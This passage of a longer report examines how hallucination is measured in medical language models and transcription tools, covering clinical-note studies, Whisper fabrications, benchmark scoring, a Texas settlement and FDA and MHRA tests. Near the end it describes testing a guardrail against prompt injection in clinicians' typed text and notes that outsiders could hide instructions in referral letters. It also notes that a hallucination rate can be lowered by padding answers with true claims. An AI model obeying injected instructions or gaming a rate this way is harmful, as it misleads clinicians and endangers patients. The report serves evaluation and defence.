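These results apply to the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further and could teach it to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer scores zero. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters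 wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

This theory explains mistakes in recalling facts better than mistakes in summarising a document that the model has just received. Summaries probably go wrong more often because the model replaces what the document says with typical wording. In 2024, Wael Salloum of the clinical AI firm Mendel told MDedge, a medical news site, about summaries that stated "no known drug allergies" for patients who had such allergies. That phrase is common in medical records, so a model is likely to write it.

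### False facts, unsupported statements and invented references

Medical hallucinations fall into three types, and testers have to check each against something different.

| Type | Example | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| False medical fact | An answer gives a dose above the safe maximum | Guidelines and drug references |
| Statement unsupported by the record | A note lists an allergy that nobody mentioned | The recording or the patient's record |
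| Invented reference | An answer cites an article that does not exist | A database of published articles |

A note can be medically accurate and still misreport what happened during a visit. Smoking raises the risk of a heart attack, but a note that says the doctor discussed this with the patient is false if she did not. A patient who later has a heart attack might then appear to have ignored advice the doctor never gave.

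*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives references to non-existent articles as a typical hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong. Invented references are the easiest type to catch because a search shows whether the work exists. Checking whether a real article supports the claim takes much longer because someone has to read it.

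### Hallucinations in clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted unsupported statements in clinical notes. They used GPT-4 to write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations and recruited 50 doctors to check them. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript and marked a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They also looked for relevant statements in the transcript that the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

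| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. Of the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications and 30% were negations, which mostly contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that often contains instructions for colleagues and the patient.

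A rate of 1.5% sounds low, but it applies to each sentence. If errors are independent, the chance that a 20-sentence note contains at least one hallucination is

1 − (1 − 0.015)²⁰ ≈ 26%

A doctor who saw 25 patients a day would have six or seven such notes to correct. Major hallucinations made up about 0.65% of sentences, which gives each note about a 12% chance of containing at least one. In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so fewer notes would contain one, but some of those would contain several.

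The 1.47% is also an average over 18 experiments of 25 notes each, most of which tried a different prompt or method. In one, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript, then wrote the note from that list. This was meant to make the notes more precise, but the 25 notes had 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total for all 450. The best experiments had as few as three hallucinations and no major omissions. A hospital therefore cannot apply the average to any particular product, even one that uses the same model.

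Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best prompts led to fewer errors than doctors make. They base this on an earlier study, which found an average of one error and four omissions in notes written by people. The comparison is weak because a different team counted the human errors. Asgari and colleagues also revised their prompts after seeing the mistakes on a small set of consultations, so the best prompts might do worse on new ones.

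### Invented passages in speech transcripts

A note can also be wrong because the transcript behind it is wrong. An ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, usually transcribes the speech first. Nabla, a scribe built on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million doctor visits, according to press reports cited in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026).

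*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper on 13,140 short recordings in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. Because Whisper's fabrications tended to change from one run to the next, the researchers transcribed each recording twice, compared the two versions, and checked suspicious differences by hand. They found fabricated text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true rate may be higher, because this method misses any fabrication that was the same in both transcripts.

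Of the Whisper transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful: 19% described violence, 13% included made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% imitated a broadcaster or website, for example by thanking viewers for watching. When one speaker described having a viral illness, Whisper added that the person had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics", a drug that does not exist.

The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared people of similar age, sex, race and education. Silence seems to be part of the cause. Pauses and very faint speech took up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia, against 15% for the control group, and recordings with longer pauses were more likely to produce invented text. Koenecke and colleagues expect the same problem for other people who pause often,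 such as very old patients and people speaking a second language.

OpenAI updated Whisper in November 2023, and a month later it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Chance can't explain the drop, because Whisper had invented text for about 125 of the recordings in both earlier runs. Five competing companies' services invented nothing on the same recordings, but the comparison was unfair to Whisper because the researchers had selected recordings on which it failed.

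Mei and colleagues made a fairer comparison using 6,185 longer recordings, which they ran through six transcription services in October 2023, before the update. They confirmed 56 hallucinations, all by Whisper, and 53 were in recordings of people with aphasia. This amounts to 1.2% of the recordings from people with aphasia and 0.2% of those from the control group. Both figures are minimums because the researchers checked only some of the transcripts by hand.

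Word error rate, the standard measure of transcription accuracy, would not have revealed the problem. It is the number of words the software changed, inserted or left out, divided by the number of words spoken. A stutter transcribed too faithfully can therefore raise the rate as much as an invented drug. On this measure, Whisper came third of the six services for people with the mildest type of aphasia.

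### Why published rates are not comparable

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that a later version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. The 1.4% rate from 2023 came from recordings of people talking, while the later test used only the kind of audio most likely to cause the error, so the higher rate is not evidence that Whisper got worse.

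The reported hallucination rate can depend as much on the unit counted as on the test material. In Mendel's 2024 study of GPT-4o and Llama 3, almost every summary of a patient's record contained at least one hallucination. Even a low rate per sentence would produce that result if the summaries were long.

Studies also define hallucination differently. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23% to 25% for models summarising reports of stroke treatment. In 45% of those hallucinations the model named the wrong side for the blood vessel, and in another 31% it misidentified the reopened vessel. These mistakes are dangerous, but a researcher who used "hallucination" only for details with no counterpart in the source might not count them.

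The judge may be a person or another language model. FDA scientists compared the two in Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*. Experts can recognise potential harm that automated methods miss, but they are expensive and often disagree. A model can check far more text, but may favour longer answers or those written by the same model, and its mistakes carry over into the measured rate. Suppose 1.5% of sentences are hallucinated, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the sound sentences. The measured rate would be

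0.9 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 98.5% ≈ 3.3%

This is more than double the true rate, and about 60% of the flagged sentences would contain no hallucination. As hallucinations become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the sentences the judge flags.

Many studies do not measure how often fabricated statements occur. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, found that only two counted hallucinations or errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries in which only one analysed the risk to patients.

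### Scoring the risk of an error and finding its source

Researchers have tried to make the scores reflect how dangerous an error is. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gives points for phrases that could cause harm if a patient acted on them, such as an instruction to stop a drug or to avoid seeing a doctor. More dangerous phrases get more points, and the total is adjusted for length:

score = sum of the points ÷ (1 + log(1 + number of tokens))

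The method is cheap because it needs no expert reviewers, but it does not check whether the advice is correct. Doshi generated the test questions from templates and phrased them as a patient might. In one, a patient who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for a few hours asks about waiting at home. Telling this patient to go to an emergency department would be good advice, but it would raise the score. The three main models tested were small and old. The largest gave urgent advice in 33.5% of its answers and the mid-sized one in 2%, but the score does not measure which model was safer. Wording the questions to invite treatment advice also raised the scores substantially.

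HealthBench-Hallu does check whether claims are true. The Chinese company Baichuan introduced it in *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on its medical language model, and based it on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. One model splits each answer into separate claims, and another searches medical sources and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. The hallucination rate is

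(refuted claims + 0.5 × uncertain claims) ÷ all claims

| | Refuted | Uncertain | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning setting) | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |

Baichuan's model has the lower rate only because uncertain claims count for half a point each. GPT-5.2 made slightly fewer claims that the search refuted, and it would have had the lower rate if each uncertain claim counted for less than about 0.11 points. The weight reflects a judgement about risk, and the company that chose it had a model in the comparison.

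A model can also lower its rate of false claims by padding its answers with true but obvious ones. If 2 of the 20 claims in an answer are false, the rate is 10%. Adding 20 true claims cuts it to 5%, although the patient still reads both false ones. Baichuan guarded against padding in training by merging similar claims and giving more weight to central ones, but the benchmark's formula still divides by the total number of claims.

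Other researchers have studied at which step errors begin. In *ClinHallu*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 7,031 questions about medical images. Each model had to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge, and combine the two into an answer. To test the later steps, the researchers replaced the model's earlier steps with reference versions, so that a misread image could not affect the reasoning that followed.

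Most of the errors were in the image descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, had a hallucination rate of 25.8% when describing images, 4.0% when recalling knowledge and 2.3% when reasoning. It answered 80.1% of the questions correctly, so for at least 5.9% of the questions its answer was right even though the judge had found an error in the description. A test that scored only the answers would have missed those errors. But a language model wrote the reference descriptions and another judged the results, so some of the hallucinations counted may be mistakes by those models.

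### Rates for current models

The best recent figures cover general knowledge, not clinical notes. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions in six fields, including health. Its hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate among the leading models, 26%, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company behind it. In the company's latest results, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. Models have clearly become much better at declining to answer, although the benchmark has changed somewhat since its launch.

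A model can have a low hallucination rate and still answer few questions correctly, because the rate is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus refusals. Suppose one model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly, gets 7 wrong and declines 14. Its hallucination rate is 7 ÷ 21, or 33%. Another that answers 10 correctly, gets 1 wrong and declines 89 has a rate of about 1%, but is almost useless. In an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis results, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 currently has the highest accuracy, at 79%.

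A company can revise the hallucination rate it reports without changing the model. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within about three hours (Fortune, 2026). It also lowered the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance.

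The 1.47% fabrication rate that Asgari and colleagues found in clinical notes is for a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models would probably do better on the same transcripts, but scores on general-knowledge questions cannot show by how much, because they measure recall rather than faithfulness to a source.

### Retrieval, checks against the source and abstention

Retrieval software searches a trusted collection, such as clinical guidelines, adds the most relevant passages to the user's question, and instructs the model to answer from them. This should help most with rare facts, which the model is least likely to have learned, and it lets the reader look up the source.

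Retrieval can still return an outdated passage, and the model can misstate a good one. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, GPT-4 received the full transcript for every note and still wrote unsupported sentences. Retrieval also can't supply information that nobody recorded, such as whether a patient stopped taking her tablets last week, or correct a model that has misread a scan.

A second safeguard is to compare the finished text with its source, claim by claim, and remove or flag anything unsupported. If a model does the comparison, its false alarms can waste a doctor's time and its misses can create false confidence. Baichuan's system risked more such errors because, to save time during training, it reused earlier verdicts for claims with nearly the same meaning. The company acknowledges that the system could treat claims with slightly different doses as equivalent.

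Checking that the transcript supports every sentence in the note also misses errors in the transcript itself. If Whisper adds a drug that nobody mentioned, a note that includes the drug will pass, and someone would have to listen to the recording to find the error. The check also misses omissions, which can only be found by a second comparison that looks for what is in the transcript but not in the note.

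When there is no source to check an answer against, software can ask the model the same question twice and withhold the answer if the two responses disagree. Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method reduced wrong answers for all four, but also reduced correct ones. It cannot catch a mistake that the model makes consistently.

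Adding steps to an AI system can either reduce or increase errors. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a system that divided decisions about stroke treatment among several AI agents had a hallucination rate of 20.6%, against 33.6% for a single model, and also made fewer omissions. Asgari and colleagues got the opposite result when they added a step that extracted facts first, so developers have to measure the effect of each step on their own products.

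Abstention means that the model declines to answer when it is too uncertain. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above

L ÷ (1 + L)

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining to answer. If there is no penalty for a wrong answer, any guess is worthwhile. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A 19-point penalty, which might suit a question about a dangerous drug, raises that threshold to 95%. This works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. Someone also has to set the penalty, and the right value differs between a question about a child's chemotherapy dose and one about hay fever.

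Training can also discourage false claims directly. Baichuan penalized its model during training for claims that its checker refuted or could not confirm. This roughly halved both kinds of claim and lowered the HealthBench score only from 66.2 to 65.1. However, about 45% of the remaining refuted claims matched false information stored in the model. Training a model to express uncertainty will not remove errors like these, because the model is not uncertain about them.

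A tool that leaves everything doubtful out of a clinical note will omit things the next doctor needs, but reducing hallucinations does not always increase omissions. Asgari and colleagues revised one prompt so that, among other changes, GPT-4 marked missing information as "unknown" and recorded which important symptoms the patient did not have. Across 25 notes, major hallucinations fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10.

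## 2024 to 2026: how regulators first tested for hallucination

By 2024, companies were quoting hallucination rates to hospitals, although there was no agreed way to count hallucinations. The attorney general of Texas was apparently the first official to challenge one of these rates, which he did under consumer law. Device regulators in the United States, South Korea and the United Kingdom then began to work out what evidence manufacturers should provide. The most detailed tests took place in Britain, where two companies measured hallucinations in their own products under an MHRA programme.

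### An advertised rate below 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells generative AI that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In a press release on 18 September, the Office of the Texas Attorney General (2024) said that at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. The office had investigated whether advertising that rate broke a state law against deceptive trade practices. It concluded that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals, but the press release gave no estimate of the true rate.

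The company had also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. That equals 1 in 100,000, so a hospital would have needed the definitions of "critical" and "severe" to know whether the two claims differed.

The settlement imposed no fine. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric, it must explain what the metric means and how it calculated the figure, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. The law firm Kelley Drye's commentary *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the figure. Pieces must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used in training, its products' purpose, risks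 and limitations, and which misuses make errors more likely.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. It told The HIPAA Journal that the press release misrepresented the agreement, which dealt only with how hallucination rates were reported and did not mention safety. It also said the industry had no common system for classifying the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries.

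The company was right that no such system existed, but without one, a hospital would find the claim very hard to check. The settlement addresses this by requiring a definition and a method. It does not require the rate to be low or determine whether the advertised figure was true. Holland & Knight (2024), another law firm, took the case as a sign that Texas would hold health companies to stricter standards when they measure and advertise the output of generative AI.

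### How many outputs a company would have to check

Suppose a tool makes a severe hallucination in a share p of its outputs, and the errors are independent. The chance of finding none in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a company that finds no errors must have checked enough outputs to bring that chance down to 5%. For small values of p, this means

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

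because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Claimed rate | Outputs to check, if none has an error |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

If the reviewers found a single severe hallucination, the last figure would rise to about 474,000.

Pieces had enough summaries to test, as Fierce Healthcare reported that the company's software had written more than 5.4 million. But someone has to compare each summary with the patient's record. At five minutes each, 300,000 checks would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers also miss some hallucinations. If they caught only 80% of severe ones, the company would need about 375,000 checks without finding one. A second AI model could do the first round of checking, but the company would then have to measure how many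 hallucinations that model missed.

The amount of work also depends on the unit. If "1 per 100,000" refers to sentences and a summary has 20 of them, the company could reach 300,000 sentences with 15,000 summaries. But one summary in 5,000 could then contain a severe hallucination.

The definition of "severe" matters just as much. In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, about 650 in every 100,000 sentences contained a major hallucination. Those notes came from a different product, and "major" may cover much more than Pieces meant by "severe", but the gap between the rates is large enough that a hospital would have had good reason to ask how Pieces counted.

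### What the FDA's advisers wanted to see

Two months after the Texas announcement, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting, on generative AI. FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024) record an official saying that none of the 950 AI devices the agency had authorised was generative.

The FDA asked the committee about evidence before approval, risk controls and monitoring after release. Its questions included what evidence the agency should consider for generative devices in particular, which performance measures would be most informative, and what to do when a device relies on a foundation model whose training data is largely unknown. The full questions are in the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024).

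Aldo Badano, an FDA scientist, described three ways to evaluate a generative tool, according to FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024):

- **Benchmarks** are standard sets of test cases. They allow comparisons on a large scale, but a model can come to fit the benchmark better than it fits real patients.
- **Expert review** adapts to any task but is expensive and subjective.
- **Evaluation by another model** is automated, but Badano warned of leakage between models. For example, if the judge learned from the same text as the model it is judging, it may accept the same false statements.

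All three require a good way to score text. Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops such measures, told the committee that traditional ones fail to capture medical context. Many give higher scores for shared words, so a report containing "fracture" can score well against one containing "no fracture".

The committee recommended that manufacturers report hallucination rates before approval, along with the severity of the errors, experts' assessments, the variation between outputs and the results of stress tests. It also wanted tests on unusual cases and in different populations, and a plan for monitoring after release. It did not propose a maximum rate. It thought the right measures would depend on each device's intended use, and conceded that a manufacturer using another company's foundation model might find some of this evidence hard to provide.

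Committee members also disagreed about the FDA's role, as Craven (2024) reported in *Generative AI*. Some thought manufacturers or hospitals should be accountable for these products, and some questioned whether the FDA should get involved at all. The committee did recommend a central database where users could report errors, including hallucinations.

The best data at the meeting were on human review, the safeguard most generative tools depend on. Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, a large American radiology practice, described a study of 3,000 radiology reports in which AI had drafted the impression, the short conclusion that other doctors read first. Expert radiologists found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the drafts. After ordinary radiologists edited the drafts, 1% had such errors, although the minutes also contain a figure of 0.5%.

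On the first of those figures, editing removed about four in five errors. That is a strong result, but one report in 100 still had an error that could affect care. The 4.8% includes missed findings and inappropriate recommendations as well as hallucinations.

The FDA can turn such advice into a binding test. In its briefing paper for the committee, it explained that a generative device would probably raise different safety questions from an older device with the same intended use, and if so could not use the 510(k) route. The first device of a new type could go through De Novo instead, and the FDA could attach special controls, such as compulsory performance monitoring. Later devices of the same type would also have to meet those controls, so a single approval could establish a hallucination test for all of them. Apparently no generative device had been approved this way by June 2026, and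 the FDA did not propose a specific way to examine such devices until August.

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published formal guidance sooner. Its January 2025 guideline on approving generative AI medical devices, which the ministry presented as the first in the world, requires manufacturers to define a device's purpose and show that it is safe, performs well and is clinically valid for that purpose. The guideline appears to treat hallucination and answers that change from one run to the next as risks particular to these devices, but it does not seem to set a maximum hallucination rate.

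### SmartGuideline: no hallucinations, but unanswered questions

The MHRA's AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a regulator and manufacturers test products together to find gaps in the rules. Its pilot, which ran from May 2024 to March 2025, received 40 applications, and four companies completed it, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025).

One of the four was AutoMedica, the maker of SmartGuideline. The software answers clinicians' questions by retrieving information from the guidelines of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and it cites its sources. It should decline to answer if it cannot find the information. AutoMedica compared SmartGuideline with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Doctors received clinical questions at random and answered them with one of the two systems, without knowing which. People then checked every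 answer.

AutoMedica presented interim results at an MHRA workshop in February 2025, and the pilot report updated them:

| | Hallucinations, SmartGuideline | Hallucinations, GPT-4o | Omissions, SmartGuideline | Omissions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, at the workshop | 0 of 333 | 6 of 80 | 35 of 333 | 0 of 80 |
| Early version, final count | 0 of 413 | 6 of 80 | 35 of 413 | 0 of 80 |
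| Improved version | 0 of 436 | 23 of 436 | 5 of 436 | 3 of 436 |

All six hallucinations in the early tests were major. An omission meant that the tool failed to answer a question, usually with an incorrect statement that it lacked the information.

Although no hallucinations were found in 333 answers, the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 333, or about 0.9%, by the formula above. At that rate, a doctor who asked ten questions a day would get a major hallucination about every 11 working days. The 436 answers from the improved version lower the upper limit only to about 0.7%.

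The early comparison used four times as many answers from SmartGuideline as from GPT-4o, while the later test used equal samples. Unequal samples do not in themselves favour either system, but the smaller sample leaves GPT-4o's hallucination rate uncertain. Six hallucinations in 80 answers is 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 16%. The difference between the systems is still very unlikely to be due to chance, because if both were equally prone to error, the probability that all six hallucinations would fall among GPT-4o's 80 answers is about 1 in 22,000. It would be a more serious problem if GPT-4o had received harder questions, but random assignment should limit that risk.

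Another weakness of the later test was that it measured faithfulness to the guidelines, which favoured SmartGuideline. SmartGuideline had access to the guidelines, while GPT-4o was presumably answering from its training. Of GPT-4o's 23 hallucinations, only seven involved false facts. Twelve were correct statements that did not match the underlying source, and eight involved the wrong guideline, with some answers counted in more than one category. If only false facts counted, SmartGuideline would still do better, with no hallucinations to GPT-4o's seven. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1.6% of the time.

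The omissions occurred partly because many questions were about drugs and the early version could search only the NICE guidelines. Its strict safety rules also made it poor at handling different wordings. After AutoMedica added data from the British National Formulary, the standard British drug reference, the omission rate fell from 8.5% to 1.1%. The improved version was still somewhat sensitive to wording. It could list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

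The pilot report also converted the results into risk scores by multiplying likelihood by severity, following the risk-management standard ISO 14971. GPT-4o scored 9 (3 × 3), a high risk, and SmartGuideline scored 2 (2 × 1), a low risk. SmartGuideline's score is too low. The report gave its hallucinations the lowest severity rating because the tests had found none, but that is evidence only that they are rare. An invented dose would be just as dangerous from SmartGuideline as from GPT-4o. With GPT-4o's severity rating of 3, SmartGuideline would have scored 6.

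Omissions also got the lowest severity rating, on the grounds that a clinician cannot act on an answer the tool never gave. That is reasonable when a tool openly declines to answer, because the clinician can look up the guideline, but not when a summary leaves out an allergy without warning. Participants in the MHRA workshop argued that missing information can be as harmful as a hallucination, or more so, when the clinician does not know it is missing.

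AutoMedica also asked SmartGuideline 1,000 questions ten times each to see how much its answers varied. The wording changed from run to run, but the answers scored 94% and 97% on two automated measures of similarity in meaning. These scores are encouraging but a weak check on details such as doses, because two sentences that differ by a single digit can score as nearly identical.

### When one language model marks another

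People checked all of SmartGuideline's answers, which would be impractical for a product that writes thousands of notes a day. In another project in the pilot, the medical technology company Philips tested a language model as the checker. The model scored the impressions in 70 radiology reports, and two radiologists then said whether they agreed with each score.

The radiologists agreed with 78% of the model's scores for groundedness, meaning whether the findings in the report supported the impression, but with only 65% of its scores for completeness. The model tended to confuse the two, marking impressions as ungrounded when they were only incomplete. It also gave higher scores to impressions that included recommendations, even inappropriate ones.

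The MHRA concluded that using one language model to judge another could reinforce errors instead of catching them, and called for independent validation standards. A hallucination rate from an automated judge therefore needs a second figure showing how often the judge agrees with experts on the same kind of text.

### TORTUS: a filter for clinical notes

TORTUS is an ambient scribe that British clinicians already use in general practice, hospitals and emergency care. Its maker, TORTUS AI, took part in the second phase of the Airlock and wrote the account of its results in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The MHRA helped shape the questions and advised on the methods, but the company ran the tests and analysed the data.

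The clinician can record the consultation and also type extra information for the language model that writes the note. TORTUS tested two safeguards. The first, which it calls the Shell, compares the draft note with the transcript and the typed text, removes or rewrites anything that neither supports, then checks the rewritten parts again. The second, a guardrail, checks the typed text for prompt injection and for requests outside the product's purpose, such as asking for a diagnosis.

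To measure hallucinations, the company's software splits each note into short chunks and calculates

precision = supported chunks ÷ all chunks in the note

A note with 50 chunks, one of them unsupported, has a precision of 0.98. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each unsupported chunk could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. One unsupported chunk recorded advice about when to seek help, though nobody had given that advice. Another stated that the patient had never worked with asbestos, which might lead a doctor to rule out a lung disease too soon.

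TORTUS ran each consultation with all four combinations of the filter and the guardrail switched on or off. The simulated consultations came mostly from public research collections, in which clinicians or medical students had acted out appointments. The company added typed text to each, some of it written to make the model misbehave. For the real consultations, it ran the tests in the background without storing the data or changing the notes clinicians received.

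| Filter | Guardrail | Precision, simulated | Precision, real | Notes with risky content, simulated | Notes with risky content, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.979 | 0.970 | 56% | 39% |
| Off | On | 0.984 | 0.971 | 42% | 30% |
| On | Off | 0.997 | 0.990 | 13% | 17% |
| On | On | 0.998 | 0.989 | 10% | 20% |

"Risky content" here means at least one unsupported chunk that GPT-5.2 thought could affect care.

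The filter alone cut the unsupported share of the text from 2.1% to 0.3% in simulated consultations and from 3.0% to 1.0% in real ones. It was less effective on real consultations, which vary much more in sound quality and in how people speak. With both safeguards on, one in five notes from real consultations still contained unsupported text that might influence a decision. TORTUS also reports that the filter multiplied the odds of a high precision score by 5.35 in real consultations, but the averages in the table imply a factor of about three. The difference is probably due to the statistical model, which gives great weight to notes with perfect scores.

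Precision does not measure omissions. If a note has 49 supported chunks and one unsupported one, a filter that deletes the unsupported chunk and ten supported ones raises precision from 0.98 to 1 but makes the note worse. TORTUS's product also calculates recall, which should show how much of the relevant information reached the note, but the company reported only precision for this project. The results therefore don't show whether the filter removed information that the next doctor needed.

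The filter and the precision score also depend on software that compares the note with its sources. If both make the same mistakes, a hallucination that the filter misses will also count as supported, and the score will be too high. TORTUS had hoped to develop a checklist at an MHRA workshop and have clinicians apply it to a set of notes. The participants did not get as far as writing it, and the company later completed the questions for GPT-5.2 to apply. A sample of notes checked by doctors, as in the SmartGuideline tests, would have made the results much stronger.

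### The guardrail had little to stop

In the simulated consultations, where TORTUS had deliberately inserted problem text, the guardrail on its own reduced the share of notes with risky content from 56% to 42%. It made much less difference with the filter on, because the filter was already removing most of the unsupported text.

The guardrail had no statistically significant effect in real consultations. This was to be expected, because clinicians had typed text into the box in only 15% of them. A separate analysis of 87 consultations with typed text also found no effect, but the sample was small and few of those clinicians were likely to have been trying to attack the software.

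These figures are noisy. Turning on the guardrail appeared to cut risky content in real notes from 39% to 30% when the filter was off, and to raise it from 17% to 20% when the filter was on. The guardrail had nothing to check in most of these notes, so the changes probably come mainly from the model writing something slightly different each time. Differences of a few points between two products would be equally hard to interpret.

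These results do not show how well the guardrail resists a determined attacker. TORTUS measured the guardrail's effect on the finished notes, not the share of injected instructions it blocked. Under the precision measure, typed text is also a valid source, so a false statement typed into the box would count as supported if it appeared in the note.

The risk could grow if the product changes. TORTUS found that notes were more precise when clinicians typed in extra information, partly because the software then had another source to match against. TORTUS suggests that future versions might read referral letters and hospital discharge documents. Other people write those documents, so an outsider could hide instructions in one.

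### Why there is no maximum hallucination rate

Participants in the MHRA's February 2025 workshop proposed setting manufacturers defined limits for acceptable hallucination. A regulator could agree a percentage with the manufacturer before approval, and the manufacturer would then check that the rate stayed below it after release. This would give hospitals a clear promise and make a worsening product easy to spot. The workshop's report is not official policy, and neither the MHRA nor the FDA had set such a limit by December 2026.

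One reason is that the right limit depends on the use. Some participants suggested dividing uses of language models into three zones. In the most dangerous zone, a model would never act without human oversight. Clinical notes and summaries would fall into a middle zone that needs close supervision, and administrative work would be relatively safe. The participants also wanted to consider how easily a user could detect a mistake. A doctor can more easily catch an error in a note read five minutes after the consultation than one in a summary of an unfamiliar patient's ten-year history.

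A manufacturer could also meet a single percentage limit on hallucinations in the wrong way, by making the tool decline more questions, as the early version of SmartGuideline did, or by deleting doubtful text from notes. Omissions would therefore need a limit too, and both limits would need an agreed unit and severity scale. The MHRA found no consensus on how to handle hallucination within existing risk-management methods, let alone on a numerical limit.

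British law also gives the regulator little chance to apply a limit to the products that most need one. TORTUS is a Class I device, the lowest risk class, so the company certified it without an outside check. The company argues that unsupported content can turn a scribe's output into the kind of clinical advice that belongs in a higher class, and that a limit on such content could help show when this has happened. It did not propose a number, and participants in its Airlock workshop could not agree on the boundary between documentation and clinical advice.

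In its introduction to the case studies, the MHRA instead treats hallucination as a safety risk to control, and says that only functions that the manufacturer intended could change a product's class. On that view, a scribe that hallucinates often could remain in Class I, where no outside body checks its hallucination rate. According to the MHRA case study, manufacturers of ambient scribes in Britain also have no standard requirement to report how often their products hallucinate or how easily injected instructions can change the products' behaviour.

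Even with an agreed limit, regulators would still have to choose a test. Suppose a regulator required fewer than 1% of answers to contain a major hallucination, and accepted 300 answers without one as proof. A tool with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail that test 78% of the time. To give such tools a fair chance of passing, the regulator would have to allow a few errors in a much larger sample, which manufacturers would have to pay doctors to check.

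## 2024 to 2026: bias and attacks in medical language models

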